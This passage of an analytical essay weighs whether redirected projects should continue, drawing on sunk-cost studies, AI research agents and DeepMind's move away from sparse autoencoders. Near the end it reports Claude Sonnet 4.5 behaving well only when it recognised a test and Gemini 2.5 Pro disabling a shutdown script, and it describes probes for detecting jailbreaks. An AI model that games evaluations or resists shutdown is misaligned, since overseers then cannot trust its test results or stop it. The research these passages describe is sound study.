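A better direct project is enough by itself, because the team's time is then worth more elsewhere. The other two features are only evidence. A reason that planners could have given at the start, but didn't, was probably too weak to persuade anyone then. But it may be good enough now, if the team has since built most of what it needs. The lesser use of the nearly finished tool might have been obvious from the first day, and even so, finishing the tool would gain 3.

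An unchanged plan is the warning sign that Lewis describes in people who find new reasons for their old careers. It can be reasonable when one experiment serves both aims, but a new aim usually makes some of the old steps pointless and requires some that nobody had planned. When their aim changed, Pfizer's scientists recruited different patients, tested single doses taken when needed instead of three doses a day, and developed a new questionnaire to measure the results. A team that can't name anything it would now do differently probably hasn't thought much about the new aim.

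### What an outsider would do

A better question than the start test would keep its suspicion of attached people without pretending that their work doesn't exist:

> If an outsider received everything the project now has, free of charge, would they choose to finish it for the new reason?

The outsider has no reputation tied up in the first route and has paid nothing for the assets, so sunk cost can't influence the answer in either direction. They can finish the project, use parts of it for something else, sell it or ignore it. In the worked example, they would finish the fallback. If they were given the badly designed project and the aim was worth 8, they would start again with the fresh design.

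The question is easy to answer carelessly, so a funder should ask several others with it:

1. Would the outsider finish the project as it stands, or take what is useful and start a new design?
2. What is the most direct way to pursue the new aim, and how much would it achieve with the same people and money?
3. What has the team, or anyone else, learned since the start that makes the new reason stronger?
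4. How many other new reasons did the team consider, and how far should the estimate come down for that?
5. What will the team now do differently, and what result would make it stop?

For sildenafil in late 1993, the answers were fairly good. The compound was the useful part, and no rival had one like it. Both the volunteers' reports and the nitric oxide research were new. The team planned a different kind of study, and a result no better than placebo would have been a clear reason to stop. It is harder to say how many other uses Pfizer considered, but the pilot studies tested this one directly, which matters more than any adjustment to an estimate.

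The main weakness of the outsider question is that real outsiders may not know enough to answer it. Many would probably have turned sildenafil down in 1993. Osterloh recalls that even after an encouraging pilot study, some clinicians in the field doubted whether a pill could selectively open blood vessels in the penis. If Pfizer had polled experts and followed the majority, it might have dropped the drug.

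Outsiders also find it hard to use what they receive. For some of the papers in their study, Salunkhe and colleagues gave the agents all the code, data and trained models the original researchers had released. Even then, the best agent reproduced only 41 per cent of the results. People working without the original code also struggle. In one long effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, they reproduced 162 of 255 papers. An outsider who needed 4 researcher-years to understand the tools in the worked example would spend 7 in total to gain 6, and so would decline, even though the team that built the tools should still finish.

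A "yes" from a real outsider is stronger evidence than a "no". If an outsider would take the project on despite having to learn how everything works, the team, which already knows, has good reason to continue. An outsider who declines may have seen that the fallback is worthless, or may just not want to do all that learning.

One could instead imagine an outsider who knows everything the team knows. That is the right standard in principle, but in practice the team will often be the one to say what this outsider would decide. A funder can reduce the problem by asking the team to write down what it knows that a competent outsider doesn't, and then having outsiders judge the project again with that information. If the team's extra knowledge is mostly about how to operate the tools, the funder can leave the effort of learning them out of the outsiders' estimate. If the team says it has a feel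 for what will work, it should be able to predict the result of the next experiment better than outsiders can.

When the two sides still disagree, a small study will often take less effort than further argument. Outsiders had reasonable doubts about sildenafil before anyone tested it on patients with erectile dysfunction. After the pilot studies, some clinicians still had doubts, but according to Samuels, leading urologists were enthusiastic.

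## What studies show about persisting and changing direction

The case for the start test rests partly on the claim that people hold on to projects because of what they have already put into them. Psychologists have tested that claim since the 1970s, usually by asking students to imagine running a company. The students do persist, but it is hard to show that past spending is the reason. There is much less research on how projects turn out after they change direction.

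### Finishing a plane and starting one

The best-known experiment comes close to comparing the start test with the continuation test. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked college students to imagine that they were president of an airline company that had invested $10 million in a research project to build a plane that conventional radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm began selling a plane that radar couldn't detect either, and that was much faster and far more economical. Asked whether to "invest the last 10% of the research funds" in completing their own plane, 41 of 48 students said yes.

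Another 60 students read about the same rival plane, but in their version the company had not started work on its own. An employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds to develop a plane of this kind. Only 10 students approved the spending.

| What the students had to decide | Said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finish your own company's plane | 41 of 48 | 85% |
| Start the plane for $1 million | 10 of 60 | 17% |
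| Start the plane for $10 million | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| Finish another company's plane | 37 of 58 | 64% |
| Start the plane for another company for $1 million | 2 of 37 | 5% |

In the first two versions, the company would spend about $1 million more and end up with a plane worse than its rival's. The continuation test should therefore give roughly the same answer in both. Arkes and Blumer concluded that people answered differently because of the money already spent.

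They recognized that students might expect a plane developed for $1 million to be worse than one developed for $10 million. So they ran the second version again with a cost of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. This change addresses the concern about quality, but it makes starting cost ten times as much as finishing. If the plane were worth $4 million, it would be right to finish it but wrong to start it, as with the fallback in the worked example.

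A fairer comparison would offer students a plane for free, already 90 per cent complete, and ask whether they would spend $1 million to finish it. Arkes and Blumer didn't ask this, the outsider question from the previous section. In their closest version, students judged a project at a company called Acme instead of one at their own company. The share who would finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 per cent, so some distance from the project seems to help, but most students still wanted to go on.

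Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average was 41 per cent for the partly built plane and 34 per cent for the one not yet begun. They call the higher figure inflated, but it could also be a fair judgement, since a company that has built most of a plane has shown that it can probably build the rest. The 7-point gap is too small to explain why five times as many students would finish the plane as would start it.

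Their explanation is that people don't want to appear wasteful, and they tested this with a story about a printing company. The owner has just spent $200,000, either on delivery trucks or on a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a press for $10,000 that works 50 per cent faster than the owner's, at about half the running cost. 77 per cent of students would take the offer if the owner had bought trucks, but only 53 per cent would if the owner had bought a press. Some of those who declined said that they already had a good, expensive press. The desire not to look wasteful can therefore block a sound change as well as prolong a bad project. For example, a research team that has recently built a tool may turn down a better one.

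Learning about sunk costs doesn't seem to help people much in ignoring them. In another of their stories, students have paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, which they expect to enjoy more. They then find that both trips are on the same weekend. About a third of economics students chose the Michigan trip, even though they had covered sunk costs in lectures that term and their professor handed out the question. The share was about the same among psychology students, whether or not they had studied economics.

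### Money spent and nearness to completion

Unlike an idea, a plane that is 90 per cent complete has already cost the company a lot and needs little more work. Howard Garland (1990), in *Throwing good money after bad*, repeated the experiment with five levels of past spending and found that students' willingness to continue rose in a straight line with the amount spent. But in his version, projects with more past spending were also closer to completion, so either factor could have produced the result.

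In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of how complete a project was. They asked 582 business students to imagine running a company with $10 million to develop a material that would hide submarines from sonar. The company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and the engineers reported that the work was 10, 50 or 90 per cent complete. Conlon and Garland used every combination of these figures, and gave some students no figure for one or both. They asked how likely the students were to authorise the next $1 million.

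Nearness to completion raised the average likelihood, from 60 per cent when the work was 10 per cent complete to 72 per cent when it was 90 per cent complete. The amount spent had no clear effect. The averages were 62, 68 and 65 per cent as spending rose, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The students who had spent more also had less of their budget left, so Conlon and Garland ran a second experiment with 226 students, using the plane story again. In every version that mentioned a budget, $9 million remained. The results were even clearer. The table's third column is a simple projection from the first two, and the students didn't see it.

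| Spent so far | Complete | Cost of the rest at the same rate | Likelihood of authorising the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40% |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39% |
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59% |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58% |

Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing the project may replace making money as the goal, which they consider no more rational than honouring sunk costs. But a team can also reasonably become more willing to continue as less work remains. In the worked example, the whole project takes 10 researcher-years and the fallback is worth 6. If a fraction *c* of the work is complete, finishing takes 10 × (1 − *c*), which is less than 6 once *c* is above 0.4. A team should therefore stop when the work is 10 per cent complete and continue when it is 90 per cent complete, even if it ignores what it has spent.

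The students' choice was similar. The next $1 million may well finish a plane that is nearly complete, but it pays for only a small part of the work on one that has barely begun, and the company then faces the same decision again. So some of the apparent clinging in the original experiment is probably a sensible response to a low remaining cost, which people applying the start test would ignore.

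Some of it probably isn't sensible. In the first experiment, students rated the rival's product as a bigger threat when their own project was 10 per cent complete (67 out of 100) than when it was 90 per cent complete (58), even though progress on their own product doesn't make a rival's any worse. Conlon and Garland think enthusiasm may keep people from looking critically at the competition. The pattern didn't clearly reappear in the second experiment.

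The missing effect of money spent also doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect. If $9 million has bought only a tenth of a plane, the rest could cost $81 million, so students who worked this out should have been much keener to stop than those told that $1 million had bought the same progress. They weren't, perhaps because they didn't do the sum or because a real sunk-cost effect cancelled out the bad news. Conlon and Garland admit that such a project would suggest terrible management, and that more realistic combinations of spending and progress would make a better test.

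### Larger studies and replications

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 results from research between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about whether to put more money into an unfinished project from decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. Overall, they found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect, though its size depended on the kind of decision.

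The effect was stronger among students and younger people, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the classic experiments to senior scientists. Training in economics made no reliable difference. Experience of the particular business may matter more. Roth and colleagues describe a 1990 study, by Garland and two others, in which people familiar with the decision showed no sunk-cost effect. That study was about oil exploration, where spending money without finding oil is also evidence that there may be none. Research is often like this. A meta-analysis also has the faults of the studies it includes, and several of the older ones did not separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being close to completion.

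The sunk cost effect may vary a great deal between groups of people. In *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) gave identical questions to 6,438 people from 11 sources, including commercial survey panels and a student laboratory. They tested five well-known effects, including sunk cost, and found that effect sizes differed substantially between sources. They trace such differences to factors such as how closely people pay attention and whether they have seen the questions before. A funder therefore can't use a percentage from one group of students as an estimate of a typical research team's bias.

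Studies using real money give weaker results than hypothetical questions about planes. In one field experiment, Arkes and Blumer gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of a theatre season ticket. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with a discount used 3.3. In the second half, the groups didn't differ significantly. The final sample had only 54 people, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price may also have led people to expect better plays.

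They avoided that problem in an online experiment with 1,806 people, who bought a ticket to do a paid task of counting zeros. Everyone knew the possible prices beforehand, and the price was then set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. People who paid $2 more kept going about 1.1 minutes longer, on a task that lasted 14 minutes on average. The effect was small and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

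The same researchers then varied how long YouTube users had to wait before they could skip an advertisement, across 11,328 videos. Overall, the longer wait did not make people watch the video for longer, but it made 28 per cent more of them leave before the video began. These are decisions about using something, and a sunk-cost effect on decisions about projects could be larger or smaller.

Studies of investment decisions have produced conflicting results. In a 1976 experiment that helped start the field, Barry Staw found that business students put more money into a failing choice when they felt responsible for it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) gave people a two-stage investment and found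 no standard sunk-cost bias. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, these results suggest the reverse effect, in which a higher initial cost makes people less willing to continue. A funder therefore can't assume that past spending makes every team more willing to continue.

#### A tent and a tarpaulin

In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) used 659 participants to repeat a 1996 study by Arkes. Their replication bears directly on changes of purpose. Participants imagine that their company has spent $80,000 developing cloth for camping tents. The project is 90 per cent complete when another firm starts selling a lighter, cheaper and more durable tent. Participants can finish the project or sell the cloth for $10,000.

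Half of the participants are told that the $10,000 is the scrap value. The others are told that it would come from a roofer who wants to sew the pieces into a tarpaulin to keep rain off exposed roofs. The company gets the same amount either way, so the roofer's plans shouldn't affect the choice. In the original study, 88 per cent of participants wanted to finish the tent when the alternative was selling it for scrap, and 66 per cent when the alternative was selling it to the roofer.

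Zhu and Feldman found a much smaller effect in the same direction. It was 0.09 on a standard measure of effect size, compared with 0.23 in the original study, and its margin of error reached down to zero. For two groups of equal size, an effect of 0.09 is a difference of at most about 9 percentage points. Participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

This gives some support to a suspicion behind the start test. If people feel better about old work when it finds a second use, even one that brings them nothing, a team may overrate a revised impact route because it makes the earlier years seem less wasted. But in this story the second use makes it easier to stop, because somebody else takes the cloth. A funder who wants to end a project could try to find another group that would use its tools.

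### Scientists who change topic

None of these experiments follows a project after its purpose changes. The largest body of evidence on changes of direction is about scientists who move to new topics.

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used records of millions of scientific papers and patents. For each new paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited in recent work, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). They then checked whether the paper was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year.

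Hill and colleagues found that papers had steadily less impact the further they were from their author's previous work. About 7 per cent of the closest papers had a high impact, compared with about 2 per cent of the furthest. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and among inventors as well as scientists, and it has grown over the past five decades.

Because scientists choose when to move, those whose old line of work has stopped yielding results may be more likely both to change topic and to write a weak paper next. Hill and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at events that scientists didn't choose, such as the retraction of a paper they had relied on or the arrival of COVID-19. They found substantial penalties there too. But scientists who move because of a shock may have to hurry, and may do worse than those who plan the change.

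The pivot penalty may be stronger evidence against abandoning a project than against redirecting it. A team that redirects a project often keeps its methods and much of its reading, while a team that abandons one for a new field will be further from what it knows. Citations also can't show what would have happened if the scientists had stayed with their old topics, and a weak paper on a new topic may still be better than a fourth paper on an exhausted one.

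The penalty matters for the continuation test because the test depends on what the team could achieve elsewhere. In an earlier variation of the worked example, a promising new field yields 2.5 units per researcher-year, above the break-even yield of 2, so the team should drop the fallback. But if the team, as newcomers, would achieve over a fifth less than established researchers in that field, its yield would be below 2 and it should finish the fallback. A funder comparing projects should ask how well this particular team would do in the new field.

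Kyle Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), studied what it takes to get scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health funds research that scientists propose themselves, and also invites proposals on particular topics. Myers measured how far these topics were from scientists' earlier work, and used the money on offer to estimate how much funding would persuade someone to apply for a more distant one. Even a small change of topic required a substantial amount of money.

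This could be a sign of bias, but it could just as well reflect real drawbacks of switching, such as having to learn new methods and giving up a reputation in the old field. Myers's estimates can't fully separate the two. They also come from scientists who chose whether to apply, and those who applied may have been the ones who found it easiest to switch. Myers found that the targeted grants attracted productive scientists, whose extra output may more than make up for the cost of inducing them to switch, so expensive changes of direction can still be good value.

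Both studies track people as they move from one topic to another, but a project can change its purpose completely while its researchers stay on nearly the same topic. For example, researchers first hoped sparse autoencoders would give a complete account of a network's internal states, and later used them to find unexpected concepts. Conversely, a team may have to learn an entirely new field to pursue its original aim.

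### Founders who test their theories

Experiments with new businesses come closer to a project team's decision, because the same people decide whether to continue, change the idea or stop. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders took a course on starting a business, and the treatment group also learned to work like scientists. They had to state a theory of why their idea would succeed, turn it into falsifiable hypotheses, and decide in advance what evidence would count against them.

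Over about a year, the founders who learned this method earned more revenue and were more likely to pivot to a different idea. They were no more likely than the others to drop out in the early stages.

Camuffo and a larger group of colleagues (2024) later reported somewhat different results from four trials with 759 firms. The training made founders more likely to end their projects. Trained founders also tended to make a few major pivots, whereas more of the other founders made none or many.

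That pattern is encouraging for anyone who wants projects to be flexible but not to change purpose forever. Adner and Levinthal feared that people running open-ended projects would always find another reason to continue, but these founders both changed direction and stopped. The pattern also fits the rule, suggested earlier, of letting a project change its purpose once and then asking for results. The founders wrote down what they expected and what would change their minds. This method doesn't involve the start test and is closer to the last item on the list of questions for an outsider.

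Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the training for the differences between the groups. But pivoting wasn't randomly assigned, so the results don't show that it was good for the firms that did it. Founders who pivoted may have had worse ideas to begin with, or been quicker to notice problems. The trained founders might have earned more because they chose better changes, ran their businesses better or gave up hopeless ideas sooner. All the founders had also signed up for a course, so they were probably more open to advice than most. They usually had their own time and money at stake, while a research team is mostly spending someone else's.

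### AI research agents

AI agents now carry out whole research projects, which makes it possible to watch how they respond when a first idea fails. Researchers can read an agent's complete log and rerun the same project with a different model.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied two such projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. Those researchers then gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

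The agents handled the engineering without help. They mainly struggled to decide what to do when the research went badly. They tried several directions at first, but both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach after that. They asked for AI reviews of their drafts through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on.

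Neither agent abandoned its project. One set out to answer a research question and, when that failed, wrote a paper reporting that some approaches hadn't worked. This is a small example of a project revising its route to impact. A solid negative result can be very useful, but Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' experiments were too small to support their conclusions.

Hardly anyone would have started a six-day project to produce an inconclusive negative result, so the revised route fails the start test. It also seems to fail the continuation test, because both agents finished with more than half of their model budget and hours of time left, which they could have used to try something better. Sunk cost is a poor explanation, since an agent that was only reluctant to waste its earlier work could have kept that work and run larger experiments.

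A simpler explanation for why neither agent stopped is that the task required a paper. An agent that concluded on the second day that the project wasn't worth finishing, and said so, would have failed its assignment even if it was right. Researchers whose grant requires a publication are in much the same position. Testing whether agents are too slow to abandon projects would require a task in which stopping counts as a good answer.

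Two cases are also very few. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues did repeat one project with another company's model and software, and found nearly all the same failures. The models date from mid-2026, and later ones may well respond better to bad news.

People who build and test agents have begun to write rules for changing direction. Station, a research system described in October 2026, requires an agent to submit a new proposal before it changes direction. The agent must then state its new reason openly when it is most likely to be making excuses. Like the start test, this rule requires a fresh case, but it needn't share the test's main fault, because a reviewer can still count the code and data the agent already has.

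KWBench, a benchmark from April 2026, includes an item that rewards a model for recommending that a project end and penalizes it for proposing a pivot. The two-case study had no task like this, where stopping is the right answer. But one such item can't show whether a model can tell a sound change of direction from an excuse, because a model that always recommended stopping would do well on it. That model would also have recommended ending work on sildenafil. A better test would pair each such item with one in which the first aim fails in the same way but the evidence for the second aim is good.

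### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measures whether projects tend to do poorly after adopting a new justification that wouldn't have justified starting them. The laboratory experiments record whether people continue, but the plane and tent projects are imaginary, so there are no results to compare. Hill and colleagues measure results, but not scientists' reasons for changing direction. The trials with founders measure pivots and revenue, but Camuffo and colleagues didn't ask whether each new idea would have justified starting the firm.

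A funder with good records could study this using projects whose first route had failed and whose teams had proposed another. People who didn't know how the projects ended would read the documents from when the new routes were proposed and apply one of the two readings of the start test to each route. The funder would then compare what the projects achieved after the change, according to whether their new route had passed the test.

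If 45 per cent of the routes that passed the test succeeded, and 30 per cent of those that failed it, the funder would need about 160 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only a large public funder or a big company is likely to have that many.

Success rates alone wouldn't settle the matter either. A route can fail the start test, succeed less often than others and still be worth finishing because little work remains. The funder would have to compare the value of each result with the cost of finishing it and with what the same people could have done elsewhere. Its data would also leave out stopped projects, which would tend to have the weakest new reasons.

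Random selection would help with the missing projects. When reviewers can't agree on a revised project, the funder could decide by lottery whether to continue it, then follow both groups of researchers for a few years. If the teams that had to stop did better work than the teams that continued, the funder has been too generous with borderline cases. It could then check whether the start test would have identified the projects that weren't worth continuing any better than the continuation test.

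## Interpretability research as a test case

The people involved in one change of direction in AI interpretability have described it in unusual detail, including what they hoped for, what went badly and what they chose to do next. Other researchers have argued with them in public about most of it. However, the field does not have hundreds of comparable projects to study.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

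Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules the model follows, and its developers mostly don't know why it works. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that his field "is trying to be the biology of AI". It studies what training has produced, much as biologists study what evolution has produced.

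As a model reads, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. It would be convenient if each number stood for one concept, but most of them help to represent many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original activation from that list. In one common version, training minimises

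reconstruction error + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of the entries),

where the reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, and *λ* sets how strongly training pushes entries towards zero. As *Position* explains, the idea is that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts, but any one passage involves only a few.

Researchers work out what an entry means by looking at the texts that give it a high value. Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when it raised that entry's value, the chatbot brought the bridge into every answer. Many entries are less clear, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against.

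### Twenty impact routes

In 2022 Nanda, then at Anthropic, listed about twenty ways interpretability research could have an impact. They included checking trained models for deception, predicting how future systems would behave, and speeding up other safety research. He wrote the list in one to three hours. A small discussion group then rated the items, ranking speeding up other safety research highest and disagreeing most about checking trained models.

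Nanda later said it was better to have several routes in mind than to plan carefully from one fragile route. That is sensible for a whole field, but it also means a replacement is always available when a route fails. If twenty routes were equally good and their estimates had errors as large as in the earlier five-route example, the selection discount on the best-looking one would be about 5.6.

In 2023 a critic went through nearly all of the routes and argued that most of their aims were better pursued directly. For example, someone who wants to catch a deceptive model can question it, attack it with tricky inputs, or build small deceptive models to study. The critic expected that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a model, it would probably have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. The critic also complained that a single research programme can't serve so many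 aims well at once.

### What the DeepMind team found

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. For months it judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to become useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

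The team learned more when it tried practical tasks. In a 2025 report of mostly negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe trying to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying). They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks.

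The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the raw activation. The researchers expected detectors built from a few sparse autoencoder entries to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relies on a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe did best, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector using a single entry couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

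Part of the problem is that sparse autoencoders lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 classification tasks and found no advantage over simple baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of that work, says the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win" and were at first misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Supporters of a revised impact route should likewise look for a strong alternative to compare it with.

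Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a mistake in their data. One dictionary entry that separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what sparse autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such patterns with simpler methods. Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders and similar tools to find internal signs that a model recognises a person or place, to uncover a hidden goal, and to show that a model plans rhymes in advance.

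Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-request test was the wrong one. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might lose to a linear probe, because the test was about whether detectors generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed tasks, the tools' many known flaws, and the shortage of convincing successes. This seems a fair answer, because good reason to think that a team's people would achieve more elsewhere is enough to justify moving them, even without one decisive experiment.

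The team therefore cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. Smith and colleagues still expected them to be useful in some situations, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

### Rules for exploring

The team's new approach, which Google DeepMind set out in December 2025, relies on "proxy tasks". These are objective tests on today's models that are meant to show progress towards a goal for future ones. A focused project starts with an impact route and chooses its task early. An exploratory project can follow the researchers' curiosity, but under several rules:

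- It should start somewhere likely to matter for several reasons, such as the behaviour of models that reason at length.
- The researchers set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks.
- Every few days they stop and ask what they have found. At the end they look for a proxy task that can validate it, ideally with help from someone outside the project.
- If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, with another time limit.

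The team accepts a task that is "post-hoc fit" to the findings, so nobody needs to have predicted it. For example, researchers studying why models make things up came across entries that seemed to show whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They tested this by changing those entries, and could make the model invent answers or claim not to know.

Choosing the test after the finding carries some of the same risk as choosing an impact route after the first has failed. If a worthless finding has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one task, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent tasks, so researchers should report how many they tried. But a finding can still fail a task, whereas a new impact route often needs only a plausible argument. The test of the known-or-unknown entries was also fairly demanding, because the researchers had found those entries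 without looking for anything that made a model refuse to answer.

A two-week limit also makes the choice between the start test and the continuation test matter less. If two weeks of exploration lead to a project that needs another six months, counting the exploration adds only about 8 per cent to the time required.

### Continuing sparse autoencoder research for discovery

*Position* gives the best case for continuing. When researchers have already named the concept they want to detect, they can train a detector on labelled examples and don't need a tool that finds concepts by itself.

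In discovery, researchers don't start with a named concept. For example, they may want to know which features of a headline make people click on it. They train a sparse autoencoder on representations of many headlines, select the entries that best predict clicks, and ask a language model what the headlines matching each entry have in common. They can then label headlines directly for each suggested concept and test whether it predicts clicks. An unreliable entry does less harm here than in a detector, because this later test can catch the mistake.

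*Position* describes a study in which this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. This is encouraging, but Rajiv Movva was a lead author of both the study and *Position*, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

Discovery was one of the original hopes for sparse autoencoders, along with a clear and complete breakdown of what a model represents, so a planner applying the original-knowledge reading could have considered discovery alone. Smith and colleagues thought the best justification for the field's large investment was the hope that sparse autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability. This suggests that discovery alone would not have justified so large an investment, though it might have justified a smaller project. The start test doesn't specify how large a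 project to imagine, and the dispute here was mainly about size.

On the present-knowledge reading, a newcomer would still have to train the tools, which Smith and colleagues call a major up-front cost, but could use the published methods without repeating the research behind them. This reading therefore differs much less from the continuation test than it did in the worked example, where most of the earlier work had produced tools that nobody else had.

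The verdicts also depend on whether "continuing" means using existing sparse autoencoders to investigate new questions or trying to build better ones.

| Test | Use existing tools for discovery | Keep improving the tools on the 2024 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Start test, original-knowledge reading | Might pass as a small project | Probably fails |
| Start test, present-knowledge reading | Passes if the discoveries are worth the cost of training | Can't say without costs |
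| Continuation test | Probably passes where no cheaper method works as well | Can't say without costs |
| Outsider question | Yes, for some outsiders | Probably no |

To fill the gaps, one would need to know how many researcher-years and how much computing the improvements would take, and what the same resources would achieve elsewhere. For its past work, the team gives only a rough indication, that it spent "much of 2024" on sparse autoencoders, and this would help only with the start test. The team clearly thought other work was a better use of its resources, and it may well have been right, but nobody else can check that comparison.

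The evidence on the outsider question is better, because actual outsiders have used sparse autoencoders. *Position* lists studies that use them to find which parts of proteins predict stability at high temperatures, and to examine the human ratings used to train chatbots, where toxic answers won surprisingly often. Nanda himself co-authored a paper that uses them to describe how models' outputs differ. But these researchers chose the tools for particular problems, which is a much smaller commitment than a year of a large team's work. People who tried the tools and gave up are also less likely to have published.

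One participant in the exchange with Marks doubted that sparse autoencoders were better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that need no up-front training. This is probably the most useful comparison to make next. Researchers could give two groups the same question and budget, let only one use sparse autoencoders, and count how many hypotheses from each group hold up on new data.

The 2026 version of *Position* also reports improving results for sparse autoencoders on concepts that researchers name in advance, including some cases where using them saves money. The team may therefore have cut back a little early. But pausing was fairly safe because the methods are public, so the team could resume the work without having to rediscover them.

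### Redirecting the team to other safety problems

The team also decided to use its skills on problems outside traditional interpretability. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the years of work behind them. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, if the difference also contained concepts related to misalignment. The Google DeepMind team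 thinks this is unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

Given what was known when interpretability research began, the new direction would not have justified starting it. Before 2025, models had shown hardly any sign of recognising when they were being tested, so nobody would have trained researchers to look inside networks just to deal with that problem. That is a poor reason to reject the change, just as it would have been a poor reason to reject sildenafil's new use.

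On the present-knowledge reading, the problem is important enough for somebody to start a team to work on it. But that doesn't show that this team is the right one. The team says it is good at working with a model's internals, investigating strange behaviour and testing competing explanations.

One of its examples only partly supports that argument. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The work was useful, but any careful researcher could have done it without special interpretability tools, as the critic of 2023 would have expected.

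Marks argues that if a method unrelated to interpretability beats sparse autoencoders, we should lower our opinion of interpretability as a whole, not only of sparse autoencoders. He counts most linear probes as such methods because they classify activations without explaining them. If he is right, the results that led the team to drop sparse autoencoders also weaken the case for keeping its people on nearby problems. The Sonnet 4.5 case is better evidence in the team's favor, because it is hard to write tests realistic enough to fool such a model, and working with its internals offered a way around that.

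An outsider given the whole team for free might keep it together or might send its members to other groups. Google DeepMind asks the slightly narrower question of how interpretability researchers can have the most impact. But it does tell researchers to do something else if a project doesn't suit their strengths, and says it doesn't mind whether people still call the team an interpretability team.

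The team has also changed its day-to-day work. It now tries the simplest methods first and no longer treats reconstruction error as a good measure of success. These changes make the case look less like the suspicious convergence Lewis describes, in which people find new reasons for the same work.

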